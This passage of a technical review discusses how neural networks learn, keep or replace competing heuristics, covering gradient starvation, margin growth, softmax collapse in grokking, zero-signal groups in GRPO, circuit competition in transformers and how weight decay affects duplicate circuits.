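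The 68.4% has a serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges. The researchers tuned the settings for every method in the comparison on the test environment, where the colours are mostly reversed. For spectral decoupling, these settings included when to switch on the penalty, which turned out to be step 450. The result therefore shows that some setting gets the network to use shape, but not that anyone could find that setting without already knowing that colour was misleading. The paper notes that ordinary overfitting also began at step 450, so the start of overfitting might serve as a signal that needs no test data.

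The CelebA result needed even more tuning. The researchers used a variant that pulls the logits towards a chosen target instead of zero, with a separate target and penalty strength for each hair colour. They chose all four values to maximise accuracy on the worst-performing group. Different targets for the two classes can also make the network more likely to answer "blond", which would improve accuracy on blond men even if the network had learned nothing new about hair. The fall in average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64% is consistent with such a shift.

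CelebA is a poor example of an unlearned cue in any case. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same type of network on this dataset and reached 88.3% accuracy on the worst group by changing only the output layer, so ordinary training had already produced adequate features for hair colour. They also cite later work by Izmailov and others, which found that features from ordinary training were about as good as those from specialized methods across several datasets of this kind.

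### Where the question stands in 2026

As of late 2026, it is fairly clear that learning one cue can keep a network from learning another, but that this is much less common than you would infer from the networks' answers alone. The best-supported case is still MNIST-CIFAR, where the easy cue (the digit) predicts the label perfectly and the other (the photograph) is far harder to learn. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) got networks to learn the photographs in this dataset without changing the data.

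Yunis trains a series of networks. After each one, Yunis finds the three input directions to which each weight matrix responds most strongly, then trains a new network from random weights, blocking those directions and all those blocked in earlier rounds. Training error stayed near zero, but in later rounds the networks began to use the photographs. Decoders also recovered much more about the photographs from the middle layers of later networks than from those of early ones. This is good evidence that the early networks had not learned the photographs properly. If another cue had only outweighed the photographs, they should have been about as easy to decode in the early rounds.

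Blocking the easy solution worked less well on larger image classifiers, where groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups of ordinary networks trained independently. Also, each network in the experiment with digits and photographs starts from new random weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a network that already relies on the digits would go on to learn the photographs.

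Yunis objects that spectral decoupling needs data in which no single simple cue predicts every label. In MNIST-CIFAR one such cue does predict every label, as one did for the tinted digits in the earlier calculation. The evidence that spectral decoupling works still seems to come mainly from the original experiments, which had the tuning problems described above.

The amount of training data also affects which cues a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the number needed to record whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to state than a shortcut but needs 0.1 fewer bits per example. The complex rule then gives the shorter total only when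 there are more than 10,000 examples. In the paper's partly synthetic tests, networks moved from shortcuts to complex features in the order this account predicts.

On this account, the networks in Shah and colleagues' noisy test might have switched to the bands with enough data. More data would not help on MNIST-CIFAR, because the digits predict every label and a rule about cars and trucks has no added benefit. Gradient starvation also predicts that more data would not help there, but for a different reason, so the MNIST-CIFAR experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

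The mechanism is less certain than the outcome. *Gradient Starvation* defines the effect by comparing networks at the end of training, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that it does not explicitly show the gradients diminishing during training. The newer paper finds that networks trained to recognize textures rely on a few coarse patterns, although the many fine ones predict the label better. As with the noisy bands, the networks relied on an easy cue when a better one was available, so which cue a network learns can't depend only on how completely that cue removes the error.

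Differences in learning speed must be part of the explanation, and they depend on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of the optimizer Muon. In a two-layer linear network trained on squared error from small starting weights, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, strongest first, while spectral gradient descent learns them all at the same speed. With spectral gradient descent, then, a network would not learn an easy cue early enough for it to starve the others of gradient.

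The theorem concerns separate components that the network needs in order to fit the data, rather than two cues that each predict the same label, so it doesn't establish a remedy for starvation. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that faster learning can make a network rely more on misleading cues. Equal learning speeds could let a network learn the harder cue in time, but they could also help it learn shortcuts that ordinary gradient descent would have been too slow to learn.

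## What still changes at low loss, and does longer training replace old heuristics?

When a network can fit its training data perfectly, cross-entropy training never quite runs out of gradient. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what the remaining gradient does to a linear classifier. They proved that after $t$ steps the weights are

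$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the largest-margin solution, meaning the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Residual errors shrink exponentially as margins grow, so the examples with the smallest margins soon supply nearly all the gradient, and the weights turn towards whatever raises those margins.

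The weights turn toward their final direction extremely slowly. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the gap between their current and final directions falls only as $1/\log t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops a thousandfold while the gap halves, and the gap doesn't halve again until step $10^{12}$.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization. From epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the error on held-out images went from 9.1% to 8.9%. The held-out loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, since growing weights also make the network more confident in its mistakes. The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when a single layer is training. *Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li later extended the result to a broad class of deep networks and observed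 the margin growth on MNIST and CIFAR.

### What margin growth does to an old heuristic

In the linear model of the tinted digits, with colour twice as strong as shape, the 4-to-1 split between them is already the largest-margin solution, so late training does not change it. If one image in a thousand has the wrong colour, the largest-margin solution ignores colour completely, because shape would need extra weight to offset any weight on colour in the miscoloured images.

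Let $c$ be colour's contribution to the margin of an ordinary image and $s$ the contribution of shape. The margin is $s+c$ on ordinary images and $s-c$ on miscoloured ones. Gradient descent first raises $c$ to about 5.0 and then lowers it as the network learns shape, so the network does unlearn part of the colour rule. The decline ends when the ordinary images push $c$ up as hard as the miscoloured ones push it down:

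$$999\,e^{-(s+c)} = e^{-(s-c)}, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 999 \approx 3.45.$$

Shape's contribution cancels out, so colour's contribution stays at 3.45 however long training continues. Its share of the total shrinks because $s$ keeps growing with the logarithm of time. If shape's contribution is twice colour's at some step, it takes about 32 times as many steps to reach three times colour's, and about a trillion times as many to reach ten times. The network classifies every training image correctly but never removes the old colour rule. The learning signal is weak here, as claim (b) says, but a stronger one would not remove the rule either, because the gradients from the two groups of images cancel.

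### Small errors and large steps

All this assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common optimizer for transformers, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. If every gradient shrinks a thousandfold, the steps stay about as large as before. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated how long this lasts. At Adam's usual settings and with exact arithmetic, the steps stay close to full size until the margin reaches about 18, where the residual error is roughly one in a hundred million. (They measure the margin against all the wrong answers combined.)

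This undermines the argument's first step, that a network changes in proportion to its remaining errors. Adam also changes how much each feature contributes. In an idealized version, every weight moves at the same speed, so the contributions of colour and shape are proportional to their strengths rather than to the squares of those strengths. At a total logit of 5, colour then contributes 3.33 and shape 1.67, compared with 4 and 1 under gradient descent. Shape alone would give the right answer a confidence of 0.84.

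Adam can even move the weights in directions that leave the outputs unchanged, because it rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which generally gives the update a component in those directions. Consistent with this, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam did not converge to the largest-margin solution that gradient descent reached. But there is no reason for this extra movement to favour merging heuristics, since it depends on how the network divides its computation among its weights.

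### When rounding stops learning

In practice, rounding can also make the gradient disappear. A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. The softmax function involves such a sum. Once the right answer's logit is far enough ahead, the wrong answers' terms are too small to change the total, so the right answer's computed probability is exactly 1 and its residual error is exactly 0. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) named this softmax collapse. Barron and colleagues put the threshold at a margin of 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. In bf16, a 16-bit format, it is only 5.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.6%.

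Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training pairs, test accuracy rose until softmax collapse set in, and it stopped rising earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. With only 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved. Manually setting the right answer's gradient to zero halted progress in much the same way.

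They then replaced the exponentials in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. Networks trained with this "StableMax" learned the general rule from 40% of the pairs, still without weight decay. However, StableMax also makes the errors themselves much larger. With two answers and logits of 17 and −17, the error is 0.3%, compared with about $10^{-15}$ for softmax. The improvement could have come from stronger gradients as well as better rounding.

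The correction by Barron and colleagues is a cleaner test because it computes the same loss more accurately. On the task $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97, again without weight decay, the ordinary and corrected versions both reached 61% test accuracy by about step 1,250, when the margin hit the 32-bit threshold. The ordinary version's loss then spiked and its accuracy fell to 23%, while the corrected version's accuracy rose to 85%. A network can therefore keep learning a general rule when its typical training error is below one in ten million, at least with Adam, which was set in this test to keep its steps large at even smaller errors. This is strong evidence against the premise that such errors are too small to matter.

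Adam's running averages explain the spike. They decay while the gradients are zero, so when a few examples slip back below the threshold and their gradients return, Adam divides those gradients by a very small number and takes a huge step. The corrected loss removed the spikes, and in a companion test with weight decay, all five networks generalized sooner than their ordinary counterparts. This matters for the merging view because Pope had read similar spikes as moments when a general circuit replaces several shallow ones. Rounding errors may have caused those spikes, and the networks in these tests generalized without them.

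Prieto and colleagues also found that after a network has fitted its data, the gradient points largely towards scaling up all the logits, which makes the network more confident in its existing answers without changing them. When they removed the part of the gradient that lies along the current weights, networks generalized almost without delay. The gradient had contained a useful signal all along, mixed with a much larger push towards confidence. The problem is therefore better described as a late gradient that mostly reinforces what the network already does than as a missing gradient.

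### Text is never fully predictable

Language models in pretraining rarely reach the near-zero loss that the argument requires, because many words have several possible continuations. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" each follow some phrase half the time. The best prediction gives each a probability of 0.5, which leaves a loss of 0.69 and a residual error of 0.5 on every occurrence. Each example still produces a large gradient, but the errors have opposite signs depending on which word comes next, so the gradients average to zero.

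A new feature gets a learning signal when the network's errors correlate with it. Suppose "tea" is right 80% of the time in texts about the afternoon and 20% of the time in texts about the morning, but the network still predicts 0.5 everywhere. The average error is then 0.3 in one group and −0.3 in the other, so a feature that detects the time of day gets a strong learning signal. The loss can be high without such a signal, and having other good features doesn't remove it.

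Redundant features fare worse. Once the network predicts 0.8 and 0.2 correctly using one feature, the average error is zero in both groups, so a second feature that marks the same distinction gets no average gradient. With fully predictable labels, the second feature would still get a little, because the logit would keep growing forever. Here the logit stops growing when it reaches $\ln 4 = 1.39$. Gradient starvation between duplicate features therefore still occurs in unpredictable text, in a slightly stricter form.

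The updates don't stop, though. At a probability of 0.8, the error on a single occurrence has a standard deviation of 0.4, and averaging over 1,000 occurrences reduces it to about 0.013. This noise doesn't fade as the fit improves, so it can keep moving the weights along flat directions, much as label noise does. The original argument still applies to text that a model predicts almost with certainty, such as the end of a long word.

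### Pass-or-fail rewards

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can remove the signal completely. In a common method called GRPO, a language model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training update weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If all the answers pass, every weight is zero and the group produces no update. The same happens if all fail. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ gives a group of $G$ answers with no update in a fraction

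$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

of cases. For groups of four, this is 81% at $p = 0.95$ and 96% at $p = 0.99$.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four answers while training a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The model got no update from 69.25% of the groups, because all four answers failed (54.75%) or all four passed (14.50%). They call this gradient starvation, but in this report the term means that one feature takes the signal away from another, which is not what happened in these groups. Most of the groups without an update were complete failures, where the model still had plenty to learn, so only the all-pass groups resemble a network with low training loss.

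Their remedy is to weight right answers by +1 and wrong ones by −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. In groups of four, this raised test accuracy to 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the standard method and 25.5% before training. In groups of eight, where uniform results are rarer, the standard method reached 81.7% and the remedy 85.8%. The remedy mainly made existing solutions more frequent and seems to have added few new ones. It raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 11.9 percentage points, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts by only 2.2 points. A pass-or-fail reward also scores all successful strategies equally, so it doesn't favor one over another.

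### A strategy that rises and then disappears

Experiments that follow a network's strategies over a long training run test claim (b) more directly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a small two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each input showed two characters with their labels and then a third character, the query, which belonged to the same class as one of the two. The labels stayed fixed throughout training, so two strategies worked:

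- *In-context learning*: find the matching character in the input and copy its label.
- *Context-constrained recall*: remember which label belongs to the query's class, find that label in the input and copy it, whichever character it stands next to.

Swapping the two labels in the input showed which strategy a network used, because in-context learning gives the swapped label and recall gives the original one. In-context learning appeared first and dominated for a time. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and by the end recall had taken over completely. A working strategy can therefore disappear during ordinary training, with no weight decay reported.

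The new strategy reused much of the old circuit. The second layer, which finds a label and copies it, hardly changed. The first layer's attention heads stopped passing information from each item to the next and instead attended to their own position. This is closer to rewiring than to the merger Pope describes, but it shows how a network can replace a strategy without building a complete new circuit beside the old one.

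Recall replaced in-context learning because it eventually did the task better. In-context learning had to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas recall only had to look up a fixed label. When Singh and colleagues made the matching character identical to the query, this disadvantage disappeared and in-context learning persisted, including in a 12-layer transformer. So a new strategy replaced the old one only when it lowered the training loss further. When the two were about equally good, the one that formed first stayed, which is roughly what claim (b) predicts for redundant heuristics.

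The order of learning mattered as well. Some networks trained first on inputs that only recall could solve, then on inputs that allowed both strategies. In-context learning appeared briefly if recall was still forming at the time of the switch, but never appeared if recall had fully formed. This matches claim (a). But the strategies also helped each other. Networks learned in-context learning very slowly when it was the only strategy allowed, and much faster when they started with the second layer of a network that had ended up using recall.

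### How much one circuit starves another

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived the strength of this competition for a simplified transformer. The network predicts the next token either from a memorized pairing or with an *induction head*, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The memorized pairings form first. Once they are firmly in place, and if the vocabulary is large, they multiply the average gradient for the induction head by approximately

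$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v,$$

where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens, which have no pairing to memorize, and $f_v$ is the share of common tokens that are followed by something other than their usual partner.

If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.19. The induction head gets about a fifth of its normal signal and still forms, but late. This is gradient starvation in a transformer, and an exact formula gives its severity, which depends only on how often the easier rule fails. The factor reaches zero only if memorized pairings always work. Musat and colleagues make some strong assumptions, including fixed value matrices in the attention heads, but their experiments with standard training showed the same delay.

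This kind of starvation can favour different mechanisms at different points in a long training run. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. In each process, the next state depends only on the current one and is partly random, so the loss cannot approach zero. A network can generalize by using an induction head to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence. It can also memorize all the processes, identify which one produced the sequence and recall that process's probabilities. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training processes but fails on new ones.

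The result depended on the number of processes. With fewer than about 94, networks memorized without first forming an induction head. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000, they formed an induction head but later lost it and memorized instead. With more than that, they kept the induction head.

An early lead decided which circuit formed first. Slowing only the induction head's learning roughly doubled the lower threshold, and giving the network a label for the process behind its input raised that threshold tenfold. Gibson and colleagues explain this with a network that mixes the predictions of two circuits. The circuit that already predicts better gains weight in the mixture, so the other gets less gradient. But the lead was temporary because the slower circuit could still lower the loss.

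The late switch also goes against Pope's hypothesis. The induction head works on every training sequence, while memorizing any one process helps with only a small fraction of them, so reinforcement from many examples should have protected the more general induction head. Longer training replaced it with memorization because memorization fitted the training data better.

### When two rules fit equally well

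None of these replacements involved strategies with the same training loss. Musat and colleagues studied a close case, a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer. It can build an induction head from any two of its layers, so three circuits can do the same job. When they varied two of the starting weights, different circuits won, often with sharp boundaries between the ranges of weights that favored each one. The circuit with the largest starting weights didn't always win, because a large starting weight in one circuit could help a second by holding back a third. In this example, competition during learning mostly prevented duplicate circuits from becoming established.

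Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, tested two rules that agree on every training example. Their artificial documents assign an item the same value several times and later assign it a new value once. The network has to give the current value, so "take the most recent value" and "take the rarest value" are both always right. They trained 75 transformers with 26 million parameters each, three on each of 25 versions of the data. All 75 reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

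To separate the rules, they edited test documents so that the old value appeared once and the new value several times, with the latest assignment unchanged. A network that relies on rarity should then give the old value higher odds. In one version of the data, the edit raised the old value's odds in 10% of documents in one run, 48% in another and 98% in the third. The runs differed by more than 30 percentage points in 13 of the 25 versions. The data did not determine how a network treated repetition, and accuracy did not reveal the difference.

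The treatment could also change after a network had solved the task. One network had a working retrieval circuit by step 5,000. Between steps 6,000 and 10,000, the edit raised the old value's odds in 23% to 36% of documents. That share reached 86% at step 12,000 and settled at 94%. Accuracy was 100% throughout, and the training loss did not change suddenly.

This is the clearest case here of a network changing its internal rule when the change could not improve accuracy, and it counts against the idea that heuristics stop changing once error is low. But the direction of the change varied across runs, so it isn't evidence of merging. Task error was also not the only influence on the weights. The runs used weight decay, and the loss covered every token, including values drawn at random for each document, which kept many individual errors large.

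The same networks also dropped an early shortcut while their error was still high. Before they could retrieve values, some of them copied whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end of the document. When the right value could be at three different distances, this shortcut could be right at most a third of the time, and the networks came within 2% of that limit. They then switched abruptly to retrieval, after roughly 4,000 to 6,000 steps on average when documents repeated the old value three times, and after about 400 steps when they repeated it 12 or 16 times. This result is consistent with the starvation view, because a shortcut that fails on two-thirds of examples leaves a strong training signal for its replacement.

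### Old cues after fine-tuning

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* tested whether further training on new data removes a heuristic that no longer helps. The networks trained first on CIFAR-10 photographs that contained a small box whose position indicated the label, then on 2,500 photographs without boxes. The table gives the test accuracy of networks for which 80% of the original training images had the box. A network that ignores the box should have the same accuracy in the first three columns and about 10% in the last.

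| Further training | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| All layers, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Output layer only | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

With a small learning rate, the networks classified photographs without boxes reasonably well, but when a box was present, their predictions depended almost entirely on the box. The old heuristic had survived nearly intact, probably because images without boxes hardly activate the box detectors. The detectors then cause no errors, so the gradient does not weaken them.

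This also explains why retraining the output layer worked much less well than it had for Kirichenko and colleagues. Gradient descent removes a heuristic only after it causes errors, and their retraining images included misleading backgrounds, so relying on the background caused errors that training could correct.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the paper's own method, adds the missing pressure to stop relying on the box. It takes some of the original images with boxes and trains the network to represent them like images without boxes. It also pushes the weights to a place where the straight line back to the old solution crosses a region of high loss. The paper found that curved paths of low loss can join networks that rely on the box to networks that rely on the photograph, but straight paths cannot. Ordinary fine-tuning at modest learning rates doesn't follow these curved paths.

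Large learning rates did make networks ignore the box, but the paper warns that they are likely to damage other useful features. Even fine-tuning at a small learning rate changed how networks worked if the box had given away the label in every original training image. These networks had learned nothing usable about the photographs, so they had to build new features to classify images without boxes. Networks that had learned both cues could rely on the photograph instead, which protected the box rule from being overwritten.

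## Does regularization merge duplicate heuristics or spread them?

The loss did not weaken the box rule during fine-tuning. Weight decay acts on every weight whether or not the network makes errors, so it is the obvious candidate for removing duplicates. Whether it removes them depends largely on how the penalty for two copies of a heuristic compares with the penalty for one.

### The cost of a second copy

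Take a path of $L$ weights, one per layer, that turns an input of 1 into an output $c$. The output is the product of the weights, so the squared size of the path is smallest when every weight equals $c^{1/L}$, and that size is $Lc^{2/L}$. Now let two separate paths produce $c/2$ each. Together they cost

$$2L\left(\frac{c}{2}\right)^{2/L} = 2^{\,1-2/L}\cdot L\,c^{2/L}.$$

With one layer, the L2 penalty on the two copies is half the penalty on a single path, so regularization favours keeping both. With two layers, the penalties are equal. With three layers, the penalty on the copies is 26% higher, so regularization favours a single path.

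An L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each weight, changes the factor to $2^{1-1/L}$. It is neutral for one layer and favours a single path from two layers on. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights always charges double for a second copy. The table shows the cost of two half-strength copies relative to one full-strength path:

| Layers copied | L2 penalty | L1 penalty | Number of weights |
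|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.68 | 2.00 |

The calculation assumes that the two paths give the same output on every input, that the network adds their outputs, and that nothing but the weights scales the signal. It also assumes that they share no weights, which is the least realistic part. Suppose a three-layer network has one first weight $u$ and one last weight $w$, and duplicates only the middle weight, so that its output is $uw(v_1+v_2)$. For a given sum, $v_1^2+v_2^2$ is smallest when the two are equal, which is the one-layer case again. So the relevant depth is the number of layers that the network duplicates. Two neurons with the same inputs and outputs duplicate two layers, and an L2 penalty is indifferent between them and one larger neuron. It favours merging only when two heuristics run separately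 through three layers or more. (A neuron that squares its input counts as an extra layer, which explains the factor of $n^{1/3}$ for the neurons that Morwani and colleagues studied.)

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proved a more general version for circuits that cost different amounts. (This is the Rohin Shah who had argued with Pope about grokking.) Let $P_i$ be the size of the weights that circuit $i$ needs to produce a standard logit, let $\kappa$ play the part of depth, and let the penalty charge for the $q$-th power of the weights, so that $q=2$ is ordinary weight decay. If all the circuits produce the same logits on the training data, the solution with the lowest penalized loss depends on $\kappa$:

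- If $\kappa \ge q$, every circuit that costs more than the cheapest one gets no weight at all.
- If $\kappa < q$, every circuit keeps some weight, in proportion to $P_i^{-q\kappa/(q-\kappa)}$.

In the linear model of the tinted digits, shape is half as strong as colour and needs weights twice as large. With $\kappa=1$ and $q=2$, the formula gives the familiar 4-to-1 split of the logit between colour and shape. The theorem assumes that training changes only the strength of each circuit. It also describes the best solution but not how long a network takes to reach it.

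### How fast weight decay works

The usual form of weight decay for transformers multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay rate. A weight that gets no gradient falls to 37% of its original size after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay rate of 0.1, both common for language models, this takes about 33,000 steps.

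An idle heuristic fades faster than its weights do, because its output scales with the product of those weights. A three-layer path falls to 5% of its strength in one such period, provided no other computation uses the same weights. But fine-tuning often uses much smaller learning rates. At a rate of 0.00001, the period is a million steps, so a short run barely weakens an idle heuristic.

Duplicates that are still in use behave differently. Decay shrinks both copies in the same proportion, so decay alone never changes the balance between them. It does lower their combined output, which brings back some residual error, and gradient descent then rebuilds both. Under plain gradient descent, the weights of a path with $L$ equal weights of size $w$ grow at the proportional rate

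$$\frac{1}{w}\frac{dw}{dt} = r\,w^{L-2} - \lambda,$$

where $r$ is the strength of the learning signal. With one layer, the smaller copy regrows proportionally faster and the two even out. With two layers the ratio stays as it was. With three, the larger copy regrows faster and gradually takes over.

Low training loss doesn't stop the merging. Decay keeps the errors just large enough for the gradients to counter it, so the speed of merging depends on the decay rate. Suppose two three-layer copies start with 55% and 45% of an output whose total stays constant. The smaller copy's share falls to 1% after about 3.8 periods, or 125,000 steps at the language-model settings. In this model, claim (b) is false for duplicates that run through three or more layers, but only if training continues long enough. Exactly equal copies would never separate without noise.

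The optimizer can reverse this result. In the idealized version of Adam used earlier, all weights move at the same speed, so the larger copy regrows no faster than the smaller one. Weight decay shrinks larger weights more in absolute terms, so the gap between corresponding weights falls by 63% per period at any depth. Real Adam behaves somewhere between this version and plain gradient descent, so we can't tell from this calculation what happens in a transformer.

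### What modular-addition networks delete

Small networks trained on modular addition are a good test because researchers know the algorithm they learn and can track each part of it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of all pairs, about 3,800 examples, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay rate of 1. The decay period was therefore 1,000 steps, so the 40,000-step run covered 40 periods. A language model at the settings above covers three periods in 100,000 steps.

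The network memorized its training examples in the first 1,400 steps but ended up using the wave-based algorithm described earlier. To find out when it switched, Nanda and colleagues took the wave frequencies that the final network uses, removed them from the logits at every stage of training, and measured the loss on the training examples. Removing them should do little harm if the network still relies on memorized answers. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the loss after removal rose steadily while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, so the network was already moving from memorized answers to waves. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, which they call the clean-up phase, the squared size of the weights dropped sharply and test accuracy jumped.

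This is large-scale replacement at low training loss, which contradicts claim (b) for networks with strong weight decay. But the waves formed alongside the memorized answers, which then faded, and the measurements show no sign that old parts merged into the new circuit. The removal was not quite complete, since the loss fell by another 70% when Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the wave components from the final logits.

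The replacement also did not produce a single circuit. The final network used five frequencies, and 433 of its 512 neurons each specialized in one, which explained at least 85% of the neuron's variation. The five groups of neurons work in parallel, and another 26 decay periods after the clean-up did not reduce them to one. Deleting any of the five raised the loss considerably, so they are not exact duplicates. This fits Morwani and colleagues' result that many frequencies together give the largest margin.

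### Cheap circuits win, whether or not they are general

Varma and colleagues explain the clean-up by the efficiency of each circuit. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large logits from small weights. Memorizing requires larger weights with every added example, while the general rule requires the same weights for any number of examples. With enough data, the general rule is more efficient. If the network also learns it more slowly, weight decay moves the network from memorized answers to the general rule long after both could fit the training data.

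Varma and colleagues tested several predictions of this account on one-layer transformers. To measure the weight size that memorizing requires, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. These networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit as the dataset grew, whereas networks that used only the general rule did not.

A second prediction was that a network could "ungrok". The researchers took networks that had learned the general rule from all the data and continued training them on a small subset, where memorizing should require smaller weights than the general rule. Once the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. The subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Training accuracy stayed perfect, so training errors can't explain why memorized answers replaced a working general rule, which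 is hard to reconcile with claim (b). The result is equally hard to reconcile with Pope's view, because a collection of narrow circuits replaced a general one.

The third prediction was that on datasets near the crossover, where the two solutions are about equally efficient, the network might end up with either one or a mixture. Out of 200 runs, at least six ended with a clear mixture and middling test accuracy, and many others passed through one. In one run, test accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million steps (10,000 decay periods at the settings used) before rising to 100%, with a sudden drop in the size of the weights. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a more efficient version of the general rule.

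Mixtures that last this long are evidence against applying the depth calculation as if the two circuits had fully separate paths. A one-layer transformer passes a signal through an embedding, an attention layer, two further weight matrices and an output matrix, so with separate paths the calculation predicts that one circuit will produce the whole logit. Mixtures require $\kappa<2$. In Varma and colleagues' grokking simulation, for example, $\kappa=1.2$ and the memorizing circuit needs twice the parameter norm to produce the same logit, yet the formula still gives it a ninth of the total. Perhaps the two solutions in the transformer share most of their layers, which would reduce the number that the network duplicates.

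Weight decay can't be the whole explanation of grokking, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because some networks generalize late without it. Barron and colleagues' networks did so once the rounding errors were gone. The crossover also depends on where training starts. Networks that started from the general rule reached about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000. If decay always led to the most efficient solution, the starting point would not matter. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents circuit efficiency as an account whose predictions held up, alongside the clean-up phase.

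### Why several frequencies survive

If the clean-up removes memorized answers, it might also have reduced the number of frequencies. Ding and colleagues tracked every frequency in networks that add modulo 59. A 30,000-step run covered 150 decay periods of 200 steps each. The gradient on the number embeddings peaked around step 100 and was close to zero after step 1,000. From then on, weight decay was the main influence on each frequency's strength.

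Training removed the losing frequencies. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle, and the circles of the losing frequencies shrank towards their centres. Frequencies that were stronger in the starting weights were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85. Larger embeddings let more frequencies survive, and stronger weight decay left fewer. Without weight decay, all of them survived, but the network failed to generalize.

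An experiment with altered starting weights gives the best evidence that the surviving frequencies are partly redundant. Trained networks normally keep at least three frequencies and do poorly when cut down to two. But when Ding and colleagues started a network with only the two strongest frequencies, it solved the task with those two and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷. The third frequency was therefore unnecessary, even though deleting it after training did damage. The remaining circuits can't adjust during a deletion test, so a circuit can look indispensable when a little more training would have replaced it.

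The network did not end up with just one frequency, though. When only one frequency had any strength at the start, the network had four by the end of training. When it started with two frequencies chosen at random, it ended with at least three. These runs gave weight decay ample time to remove the extra circuits, so a lack of training can't explain why they remained.

Theoretical work from 2026 suggests that weight decay filters frequencies more than it merges them. In the two-layer networks analysed in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), decay sets the same survival threshold for all frequencies, and the starting weights and competition between patterns determine which ones cross it. The growth equation above gives a simple version of this threshold. With two layers, a path of any size grows only while its learning signal $r$ exceeds the decay rate $\lambda$. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics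 of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that when a neuron starts with all frequencies at equal strength, the frequency with the best-aligned phases comes to dominate that neuron. Different frequencies can dominate different neurons, so the network can keep several frequencies even when competition within each neuron is strong.

Weight decay can also set the threshold too high for any heuristic to pass. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks of about 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10. They generalized in 20% of runs without weight decay and in 90% at a decay rate of 0.1. At a rate of 1, none generalized, and the best held-out accuracy averaged 2%.

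### Copies that correct each other

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a second algorithm for the same task, called the "pizza". The "clock" algorithm places the two numbers on a circle and adds their angles. The pizza averages their two positions and checks which slice of the circle's interior the midpoint falls in. The pizza needs no multiplication, so networks without working attention tend to learn it. It works less well when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

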